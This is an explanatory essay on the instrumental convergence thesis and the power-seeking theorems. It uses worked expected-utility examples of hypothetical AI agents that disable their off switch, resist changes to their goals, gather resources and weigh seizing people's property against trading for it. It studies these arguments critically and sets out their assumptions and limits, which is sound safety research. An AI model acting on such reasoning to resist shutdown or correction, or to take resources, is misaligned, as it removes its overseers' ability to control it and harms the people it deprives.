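# Instrumental convergence: why different goals may share the same subgoals, and whether having a body changes them

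## What the thesis says and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to share some intermediate goals, mainly staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. It comes from research on artificial intelligence and underlies much of the worry that a capable AI system with a harmless-sounding task could do serious damage.

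A chess program plays to win, a controller in a paperclip factory runs the line to make as many paperclips as possible, and a theorem prover searches for a proof. Their final goals are different, and nobody gave any of them the goal of staying switched on. But a permanent shutdown would stop each of them from pursuing its goal.

So shutdown would hinder all three, but it does not follow that any of them would resist it. An ordinary chess program represents a board and its pieces, not its off switch. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue), states that to treat more computing power as useful, a system first has to model itself as a program that achieves more of its goals when it runs on more hardware. A system could also come to seek computing power through trial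 and error, if programmers add computing power, results improve and training reinforces whatever behaviour came before. The entry judged that machine learning in 2016 was not advanced enough for either process to be visible. Later experiments bear on whether that is still true.

### Goals, agents and expected utility

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal, or subgoal, because it helps to achieve something else. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent roughly as a system that has goals and beliefs about the external world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. He notes that a large language model on its own fits this description poorly. It fits better once engineers place the model inside a larger program that takes an objective from a user, has the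 model draw up a plan, carries the plan out and revises it as results come in.

A policy, which Tarsney calls a "strategy", is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation it might meet. A terminal state is one the agent cannot leave. Being scrapped is a terminal state for the factory controller, but a power cut that ends after a week is not.

Most of the formal work assumes that agents maximize expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher the better the outcome satisfies the final goal. An option's expected utility is the average of these numbers across its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

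Suppose the controller's utility is the number of paperclips the factory makes this week. Running the line all week yields 100,000, but there is a 20% chance of a power failure that wipes out the week's production, so the expected output is 0.8 × 100,000 = 80,000. Spending part of the week installing a backup supply cuts the maximum output to 90,000 and the risk to 2%, for an expected output of 0.98 × 90,000 = 88,200. The controller therefore installs the backup, which protects its own operation, even though its utility function has no term for staying on.

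The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the traditional reason for assuming that agents maximise expected utility, which is that other ways of choosing waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to find such faults in themselves and remove them. Tarsney doubts that arguments of this kind show that every highly optimised agent will maximise expected utility. He keeps the assumption as an account of what it is to be good at choosing means, and points out that it allows any final goal.

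### Bostrom's formulation and the two claims inside it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that there are several instrumental values whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that they are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (here called goal preservation), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Tarsney observes that many if not all of the usual candidates can be classed as power, since each adds to what an agent can do or keeps it from losing what it has.

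Two different claims sit on either side of Bostrom's "implying", and J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates them. The value claim is that certain subgoals are useful for most final goals. The pursuit claim is that capable agents will in fact pursue them. (Gallow's own version of the second is a little more careful. He asks whether pursuit would likely be instrumentally *rational*, and a prediction about behaviour then needs the further assumption that the agent does what is rational for it.)

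In the factory example, the value claim can be true while the pursuit claim is false. If the backup supply took longer to install, so that maximum output fell to 75,000, installing it now would give an expected output of 0.98 × 75,000 = 73,500, which is less than the 80,000 from leaving things alone. A controller that chooses well would not install it, even though having it would still be useful. If someone else installed it without any loss of production, expected output would rise to 98,000. Similarly, Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take to get it, even before he considers the chance of failure. Any forecast of what an AI system will do rests on the pursuit claim. The value claim alone can't support such a forecast, because it doesn't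 include the time and resources needed, the risks or the alternatives.

Bostrom's "wide range" is also imprecise, and attempts to define it more exactly have used different thresholds. Tarsney starts from the idea that an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue the subgoal. The threshold on Arbital is at least 90% of a large class of utility functions, a figure described there as arbitrary. Gallow counts an act as convergent in a weak sense if a randomly chosen set of desires selects it from *n* options with probability greater than 1/*n*. With four options, an act that 30% of goals favour passes Gallow's test but fails the other two. Some of the disagreement over whether the thesis is true comes from people having different thresholds in mind.

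### What the thesis does not claim

According to the thesis, an agent would preserve itself because doing so serves its final goal, not because it has a survival instinct. Arbital gives the example of aeroplane passengers, who all have tickets. It would be silly to infer that they have a special urge to buy tickets, since they bought them to get somewhere. Similarly, an agent doesn't need a separate module for self-preservation. It would preserve itself only as long as this served its final goal, much as a chess engine appears to guard its pawns until giving one up leads to checkmate. On this account, an agent that could achieve more by allowing its own shutdown would allow it.

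The thesis also doesn't require consciousness. It depends on whether a system selects actions by their effect on a goal, and the definitions above don't mention experience. Bostrom allows for highly intelligent systems so alien that they have no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires.

Hostility isn't necessary either. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games. The robot has a reason to stop a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, and its utility function doesn't rule out murder because it gives murder no negative weight. Omohundro compares the robot's behaviour to that of a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". The comparison is slightly misleading, because the harm comes from what the utility function omits and not from any ill will toward the roboticist.

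The thesis applies to most goals by default, but a person can design a goal that is an exception. Arbital stresses that a claim of convergence is about the space of possible agents and does not predict what any particular laboratory will build.

Omohundro's use of the word "drive" has caused some confusion. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he uses it to mean a tendency that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". In psychology, the word suggests an inner push, such as hunger, that willpower may or may not hold back. Bostrom thought that connotation unhelpful. He pointed out that filling out a tax return is a fairly convergent subgoal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

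### The orthogonality thesis

In the same 2012 paper, Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system could be very skilled at these and still have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

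The orthogonality and convergence theses are logically separate. Even if orthogonality were false and every intelligent agent were benevolent, each agent would still have reason to stay in operation and gather resources for its good works. Writers on AI risk argue for the two together because each supplies something the other lacks. Orthogonality alone suggests that an advanced system could have any final goal, which makes its behaviour look unpredictable, but convergence lets one guess at the means without knowing the goal. Someone who accepted only convergence could still object that a really intelligent system would see that seizing resources from people is wrong and would refrain. According to orthogonality, however, skill in finding means does not guarantee any particular values.

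Even together, they aren't enough to predict disaster. Tarsney lists the other premises the argument needs. One, which he is unsure about, is that developers will find it hard to be confident before deployment that they have trained out the unwanted tendencies. Gallow's worry, which he sets aside for the sake of argument, is that orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. A system trained for a particular task may be more likely to end up wanting to perform that task than to end up with a desire picked at random from all conceivable desires.

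### Where the idea came from

The oldest example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. An AI system given the task of proving it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing humanity in the process. Writers commonly credit the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, although Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* treats him only as a possible source. Some separate evidence that Minsky thought along these lines comes from Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology researcher whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. In a recollection that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Drexler says that Minsky told him in about 1990 that learning language is, for an infant, a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine could likewise develop the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into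 computers.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field) whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to alter its goal. This example includes resource acquisition and goal preservation, but only as features of one imagined machine. Omohundro made the general claim in 2008, in a paper and a talk at a conference in Memphis, where he said that he did not care what the goal was or whether engineers had built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Bostrom gave the thesis its name and wording in 2012 and credited Omohundro's work as pioneering. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he combined it with the orthogonality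 thesis to outline an argument that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence. Most of the later philosophical criticism addresses the version in the book.

### Three senses of having a body

Omohundro's standard example is a robot, but his argument doesn't depend on having a body and would apply equally to a chess program on a server. Bostrom does identify one way physical form might matter. People usually count survival among their final goals, but a software agent that can move to other hardware or copy itself has much less reason to protect any particular machine. He therefore calls goal preservation, in a sense, more fundamental than survival. Omohundro agrees that having copies makes the loss of any one of them less serious, but he still expects each copy to protect itself as a rule, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal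 than of the others'.

Talk of "embodied" AI runs together at least three things that a system might have.

Thin embodiment means running on physical hardware that can fail or lose power. Every program in use has it, including the chess program on the server.

In thick embodiment, the agent has a body whose sensors, limbs and decision-making the world can wear down or alter, and the agent must maintain that body itself. Animals clearly meet this definition, and a rover comes close if it must find its own power, work around a failing wheel and keep its onboard computer from overheating.

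Sensorimotor grounding concerns how an agent's internal representations connect to the world. A robot arm that has lifted many objects can link its representation of "heavy" to the strain on its motors, while a system trained only on text has learned the word from sentences people wrote.

Grounding and thick embodiment often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A warehouse robot may learn everything it represents from its own cameras and grippers while a human crew does all the charging and repairs, so it has grounding but doesn't have to maintain itself. A deep-sea probe could have to maintain itself yet rely entirely on maps and categories that engineers wrote in advance.

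The first question is whether the thesis is true, and the second is which of these three, if any, changes the subgoals. A body might only change how hard it is for an agent to protect itself or gather resources. It might instead make survival a final goal rather than a means, or give the agent reasons to look after others. Or a system might need grounding to have goals at all, in which case the thesis would not yet apply to a system without it.

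## The case for shared subgoals

The case for instrumental convergence makes a similar short argument for each subgoal. An agent has a final goal. Some step, such as staying switched on, would make the agent more likely to achieve that goal and would also help with most other goals. No alternative would serve the agent's goal better, once it has weighed the drawbacks. So an agent that is good at choosing means to its goal takes the step.

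A convergent subgoal has to be better than the other ways of reaching most goals, not just better than doing nothing. People often leave out this premise. In Arbital's example, a traveller could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. That would help, compared with staying at home, but someone else is selling a ticket for $400. Broad steps meet this requirement more easily than narrow ones. For most goals there is probably no better plan than one that involves acquiring resources, but there are plenty of better plans than mining them with pickaxes.

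### Self-preservation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the argument for self-preservation. He imagines a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee and remarks that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In a passage that Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes, Russell concludes that this objective creates "a necessary subgoal" of disabling the off-switch. Spelled out, the argument runs:

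1. The robot's final goal is that the coffee arrives.
2. If someone switches the robot off on the way, the coffee won't arrive.
3. The robot can foresee this and can do something to prevent it.
4. Preventing it costs less than the robot would otherwise expect to lose.
5. Therefore the robot prevents it.

Russell's wording leaves out step 4, as does Omohundro's in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). Omohundro argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess once it is off. This inference is valid only if staying on doesn't take too much away from the robot's chess.

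Suppose delivering the coffee has a utility of 10 and failing has a utility of 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Disabling the switch removes the risk but lowers the utility by 1, perhaps because it delays the delivery. The expected utility is then 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot disables the switch. If disabling it lowered the utility by 2, the two options would tie. If it lowered the utility by 3, disabling would yield 7, and the robot would leave the switch alone.

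In general, the robot disables the switch only if doing so gives up less value than the chance of shutdown times the value at stake, which here is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the chance of shutdown is only 5%, the robot leaves the switch alone, because that yields 9.5, while disabling it yields 9 even if that means giving up only the original 1.

As with the factory controller, the calculation contains no term for survival. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds that such a robot might sacrifice itself more readily than a person would, if that were the best way to get the coffee delivered. (Yudkowsky also wrote the Arbital entry.) For example, if a second robot is standing by and would complete an interrupted delivery nine times out of ten, leaving the switch alone yields 0.8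 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, against 9 for disabling it. Bostrom relies on the same point when he remarks that software able to copy itself has less reason to protect any one machine.

A longer task gives the robot much more reason to avoid shutdown. If it is to fetch 250 cups over the coming year, worth 2,500 in total, and a permanent shutdown on the first trip would lose them all, then a 20% risk of shutdown on that trip is an expected loss of 500. The robot would give up anything up to 500 to remove that risk. Bostrom's version of the argument accounts for this by starting from a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that still exists later can do more for such a goal, so it has a reason to survive. Bostrom concludes, more cautiously than Russell, that under a fairly wide range of conditions such agents would care about their survival "to some degree".

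A designer can also reverse the incentive. Conitzer considers an AI system whose primary goal is to shut itself down and whose fallback goal is some useful task. The system would do the task if it were too weak to switch itself off, but would shut down if it were strong enough to escape its constraints. He grants that the idea needs further work. Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it learns something about their wishes when someone reaches for the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses that case, which belongs with the objections to the thesis. The coffee robot has no such uncertainty, because Russell stipulates that its objective is fixed.

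### Goal preservation

An agent judges its options by its current goals, including any option to let someone change those goals. If the change went ahead, the agent would work toward something else, and there would be less of what it wants now. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change.

If an engineer reprogrammed the paperclip factory's controller to make staples, it would make 100,000 staples a week and rate each week a complete success. But the present controller decides whether to cooperate with the change, and its utility function counts only paperclips, so it assigns that future a value of zero.

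Writers on AI often illustrate the point with Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want anyone to die and can foresee that he would kill if he took it. He would refuse even though he would be glad of the result after taking the pill. Omohundro uses the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal.

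The argument covers only final goals. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, and the coffee robot would take another route if it found the corridor blocked. The argument also extends beyond software that can edit its own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers. Such an agent could in principle use its hands to modify its own hardware.

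People are a puzzling case for this argument because their final goals change and they seldom resist much. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, finds it hard to explain how such changes could be rational, since they make one's future self less likely to satisfy one's present preferences. Bostrom suggests that people often don't know precisely what their final goals are, so they want to leave room to discover them. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to remove this vagueness by working out its goals and writing them down explicitly, so that later versions of itself will serve them. Until then, a machine whose goals were hidden in a complicated program would be in a similar position to people, and its reason to resist a change would be weaker, or at least harder for it to recognize.

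### Exceptions to goal preservation

Bostrom and Omohundro both accept that an agent would sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Between them they give these cases:

- Other agents can see its goals and will deal with it only if they trust it. An agent might then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a related case, in which an agent comes to value retaliation for its own sake, even at a cost to itself, and shows this to potential attackers in order to deter them.
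- Others have preferences about what its goals should be, and the agent wants to satisfy those preferences or to frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates. Omohundro's example is much stranger: a utility function that rewards the agent for the time during which its stored utility function reads zero.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of storage or processing and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision, so the agent deletes that part.

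Omohundro thinks that few people would want to build the strange self-referring agent and that the resources needed for storage will probably not matter much. He finds deterrence more interesting, with good reason. Anyone who could inspect an AI system's goals before deciding whether to deploy it would be in the position of Bostrom's wary trading partner, and the system might serve its present goals better by really changing them than by keeping them and losing the deal. Trust and deterrence are exceptions to goal preservation, but they fit the means-end reasoning behind it, because the agent still chooses the change for its effect on the goals it has beforehand.

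### Self-improvement and better technology

If an agent finds a more efficient algorithm or a faster way to learn, it performs better for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects agents to be strongly motivated to improve themselves, but also very careful, because a botched change could alter their goals for just as long. He also thinks barriers won't do much to prevent self-improvement. If an operating system blocked a machine from accessing its own code, the machine would treat the block as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate program to do the improved computation.

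Bostrom argues that the value of cognitive enhancement depends more on an agent's circumstances. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and thinking takes time and storage. For example, a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock. Bostrom considers enhancement very valuable in one special case, when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers.

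Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs, but developing the technology, learning to use it and integrating it with the agent's other systems all take resources. Even an agent without rivals might not develop a technology, for example because it had no use for it or because the technology could threaten the agent's stability.

### Resource acquisition

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computational resources and defend itself against interference. Resources help with any objective because every action or computation uses space, time, matter and energy.

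According to the Arbital entry, an agent would use all the energy it could get if, for every plan it might adopt, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. This condition clearly holds for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but it also holds for some goals that sound modest. An agent that wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible can always build another wall around the button or store more energy for repairs, and each addition makes a failure slightly less likely.

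Bostrom argues that an agent may keep acquiring resources even if its goal has a definite end point. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips has made them and is 99% sure that they meet the specification. If success is worth 1, an inspection that raised the probability to 99.9% would add 0.009 to expected utility, and another that raised it to 99.99% would add 0.0009. Further inspections would add less and less, but never zero. If the agent had nothing better to do and using resources did not lower its utility, it would therefore go on acquiring them to keep checking. If each inspection lowered utility by 0.001, however, the agent would carry out the first and then stop. Arbital describes a safer design, in which the goal can be achieved with bounded effort in a bounded region and the agent is penalized for having a large impact on the world.

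Bostrom thinks that acquiring more resources would become very easy for an advanced agent. Once it could build a probe that repairs and copies itself, it would need only one successful launch, and the copies could colonise much of the reachable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences or to run computers that worked out how to manage the planet better. This argument for unlimited acquisition applies to what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He accepts that agents without an easy way to expand may not find expansion worthwhile, and that an agent arriving late may find that others have already taken everything. He also says that nobody fully understands how the possibility of powerful rivals would change the calculation. The argument for unlimited acquisition therefore applies in far fewer situations than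 the claim that most agents have some use for more resources.

### When trade beats seizure

An agent that wants resources could buy them. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect this even when one party is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 chips or carry out 100 repairs, while a person can make 1 chip or carry out 10 repairs. For each repair, the AI system gives up one chip it could have made, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the system gives the person half a chip for each repair, both gain.

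That calculation compares trading with not trading and leaves out theft. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, nobody has to pay people whom they can force to work or whose property they can take. The post quotes Yudkowsky's observation that Ricardo's law did not guarantee that horses would stay out of glue factories once there were cars. The stronger party may also gain more from using the land and energy that support its trading partner than from anything the partner sells.

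Suppose that an agent would gain 20 from trading and 100 from a successful seizure, but would lose 200 from a failed seizure because people would retaliate. With a 50% chance of success, seizure has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so the agent trades. With a 90% chance, the expected value is 70, so the agent seizes. Trading and seizure have equal expected value when the chance of success is about 73%. If failure brought no loss except the missed trade, the agent would attempt seizure at any chance above 20%.

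An AI system that used resources far more productively than people do might try to seize them even with a much lower chance of success. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person makes a hundred cat videos a day, and the system would try to take the person's property with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. The post concludes that an AI system will trade with people who already have some guarantee against seizure, and that trade by itself gives them no extra security. Arbital rejects "obey property rights" as a convergent strategy for similar reasons. A paperclip maximizer might make more paperclips by trading than by doing nothing, but it would still prefer to take everything if that made many more.

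### What the arguments assume

All of these arguments assume that the agent has goals about the future state of the world. An agent that cared only about telling no lies in its current reply would gain nothing from existing tomorrow. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks developers should aim for something closer to this kind of agent. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely because they reject certain kinds of action, such as escaping human control, and he would mostly avoid giving them long-term aims beyond those their instructions imply. He concedes that a system with some long-term aims might still find a harmful plan that its prohibitions didn't cover.

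How far into the future a goal extends also matters. Delivering one cup of coffee is a goal about the future, but the robot would give up at most 2 to protect the delivery, compared with 500 when a year's coffee was at risk. An agent that discounts later results so heavily that a cup next month counts for almost nothing is much like the one-cup robot, however long it runs.

The agent also has to be aware of its own situation, including that people can switch it off or alter it. An ordinary chess program lacks this awareness. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that more computing power would never lead a chess program to guard its plug, because its goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches. Omohundro's chess robot differs because its utility function concerns games won in the actual world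 and its plans can include the person reaching for the plug. The argument for convergence is about programs with a wider search space, which the post itself raises as a question.

Finally, the agent needs available actions that help enough to be worth taking. If the coffee robot could only lower the risk of shutdown from 20% to 15%, giving up 1 to do so would yield 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5, which is worse than the 8 it gets by doing nothing. A robot that could not reach its switch would not have this choice.

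*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its final goals taken together. Suppose the coffee robot also values leaving its owner in control, and would lose 5 on that value by disabling the switch. Disabling the switch now yields 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so the robot leaves it alone, although staying on would still help with the coffee.

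### How Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares use convergence to argue that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even though nobody can say what it would want. They expect current training methods to produce systems with a large number of strange goals. The supplement's examples are calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond and keeping a reward button pressed. Factories would help with all three, since they could make computers, diamonds or walls around the button. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that at least one of a real system's many goals would probably benefit from large-scale infrastructure, so the system would want to build a lot of it.

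The harm to people comes from indifference. On the supplement's page on instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would want people's resources and would want to avoid shutdown, because people might switch it off or rewrite it. It would also want to stop them from building a second superintelligence, which might force it to divide the universe or might destroy it. The system doesn't control the deadline for this last aim, and they think that could push even a fairly weak AI into acting early. They don't think several superintelligences keeping one another in check would remove the problem, because once the systems had agreed how to divide everything, they would have the same reason to exclude newcomers.

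A system with more goals is more likely to have one that calls for factories, but also more likely to have one that counts against taking what people need. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further claim, central to their *Resources for Chapter 5*, that an AI system is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. They also hold that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a system that did not care about them would have little reason to keep them around. Neither claim follows from instrumental convergence, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about people.

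Researchers also disagree about how much power a system would seek. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that superintelligent agents might value keeping their options open, as people do, and sometimes act on it, but this does not imply that they would value it enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would seek total power because they assume that it would have at least some goals that no amount of resources could satisfy, and that it could defeat humanity with little loss or risk to itself. If either assumption is false, the system might seek more resources than its designers intended but stop well short of taking everything.

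## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The arguments for shared subgoals are informal, so their assumptions are easy to miss. Since 2016, several researchers have tried to fix this by turning parts of the thesis into theorems. They describe a simplified world, define an agent that acts in it, and prove which actions the agent would choose. Researchers disagree mainly about how much these results imply about AI systems people might build.

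### Taking resources from regions the agent does not value

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe with a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions require resources, and some produce more of them. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states. If nothing that happens in a region affects the total, the agent is indifferent to that region.

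Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from a region the agent doesn't care about if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to get resources out of the region without a permanent loss, as when solar panels produce at least as much energy as went into making them. Those resources must also let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them. The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little, provided that it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

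"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 1, a 0 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent starts without energy and wants as many 1s as possible in region W, which contains 0, 0, 0. It is indifferent to region H, which contains 1, 0, 1. If it leaves H alone, the best it can do is burn one cell in W to change another, for a total of 1. If it burns all three cells in H, it can fill W with 1s, for a total of 3, but this destroys the pattern in H even if someone living there valued it.

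A small amount of concern for H doesn't protect it. If each 1 in H is worth 0.25 to the agent, it still burns everything there, because a total of 3 beats the 2.5 it could get while sparing both 1s. If each is worth 2, the agent burns a cell in W and uses the energy to turn the 0 in H into a 1. This also destroys the residents' pattern, because the agent improves H by its own standards rather than theirs.

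Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. An agent has no reason to ignore nearby resources just because richer ones exist elsewhere. A defender of Tipler's view would have to show that stripping the earth uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it store roughly another 100 million joules.

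The proofs are short, partly because the conditions contain much of the conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who found Omohundro's argument obvious. Their agent also knows enough to find the best strategy. Other agents appear only as part of how a region behaves, which the agent can predict. If the residents of H could fight back, burning their cells might leave the agent permanently worse off, and the theorem would no longer apply.

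Self-preservation is harder to fit into the model, because the agent stands outside the world it acts on. One could add a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if a certain region enters a certain state, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such solutions somewhat ad hoc. Their result is mainly about resource acquisition.

### Power as average attainable value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a result about any goal that meets their conditions, but they don't work out how many goals do. That requires keeping the environment fixed and varying the goal, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

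A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number each time it is in the state. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

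Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the power of a state *s* as:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a chosen distribution. V*(s, γ) is the expected discounted total that an optimal agent with that reward function would collect from *s* onward, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent can't control it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. For example, an agent that stays forever in a state with reward *r* collects r/(1 − γ) in total. Subtracting *r* and multiplying by the factor gives *r*, the reward per step.

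They compare this definition of power with empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of an agent's influence on what it later observes, and argue that power fits Markov decision processes better.

The power of a state depends on the chosen distribution of goals, so the environment alone doesn't determine which states are powerful. For example, if every goal in the distribution rewards shutdown and nothing else, the shutdown state has the greatest possible power.

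### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and choose to spend the rest of its existence in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. Only the reward in the end state counts. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of these, so staying on is best in the other 18.

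The symmetry argument gives the same answer without a list of all 24 assignments. In any assignment where off has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of the kitchen, the garage or the garden makes staying on best. For example, if the rewards are 4 for off, 3 for the kitchen, 2 for the garage and 1 for the garden, swapping off with the kitchen gives the kitchen 4 and off 3. Each of the 6 assignments that favour switching off therefore produces three that favour staying on, and no two of the 6 produce the same one, which gives 6 × 3 = 18.

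In the same example, if the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of *k* rewards averages k/(k + 1). The robot has three end states to choose from if it stays on, so its power is 3/4. Once it is off, it has only one, so its power is 1/2.

Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. Suppose going right gives an agent a copy of every option it would have by going left, with different states in the corresponding places, and the two sets of options are suitably separate. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations (the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states) favour going right as going left. "Most" in their theorems refers to this count. In Pac-Man, for example, there may be a ghost immediately to the player's left but thousands of possible futures in other directions. Avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions,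 even though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring system.

Turner and colleagues show by example that optimal agents do not always seek power. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and access to three end states. Another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and access to only two of those three. With independent uniform rewards, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The agent already knows its reward function, and for most reward functions, going through the state with more power only delays the agent.

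The result for shutdown has some other limits:

- It concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent ignores any temporary loss. It would spend a thousand years disabling its off switch if it could then settle in a slightly better state.
- Shutdown has to be permanent. If someone will restart the robot after maintenance, the argument gives it no reason to resist.
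- The agent must be optimal and the number of states finite, and the agent must be able to observe which state it is in. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but do not prove it.

The same count applies to every other end state. The kitchen is best in only 6 of the 24 assignments, so avoiding it is better in the other 18, the same number as for shutdown. Shutdown differs because the robot has to reject it to keep the other three end states available, whereas it can stay on and decide against the kitchen later.

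### Agents that do not optimize

A definition of power based on optimal policies can overstate what a real agent is able to do. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery. Some policy would have the reader buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win, since nobody knows which policy that is.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, which could be a utility function or the reward function that engineers use in training. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if rearranging the setting can switch its preference from A to B. It is *n*-retargetable if each setting that makes it prefer an outcome in A can be rearranged in *n* ways that make it prefer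 an outcome in B, and all the resulting settings are different. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least *n* times as many settings then favour B as favour A.

The robot is 3-retargetable from being off to staying on, which gives the same 18 to 6 split. But a procedure doesn't have to maximize anything to be retargetable. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man's setting is a number from 1 to 6. He runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and escapes otherwise. Swapping the 1 for any of the other five numbers saves him, so five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that makes him run into the ghost whatever the setting isn't retargetable.

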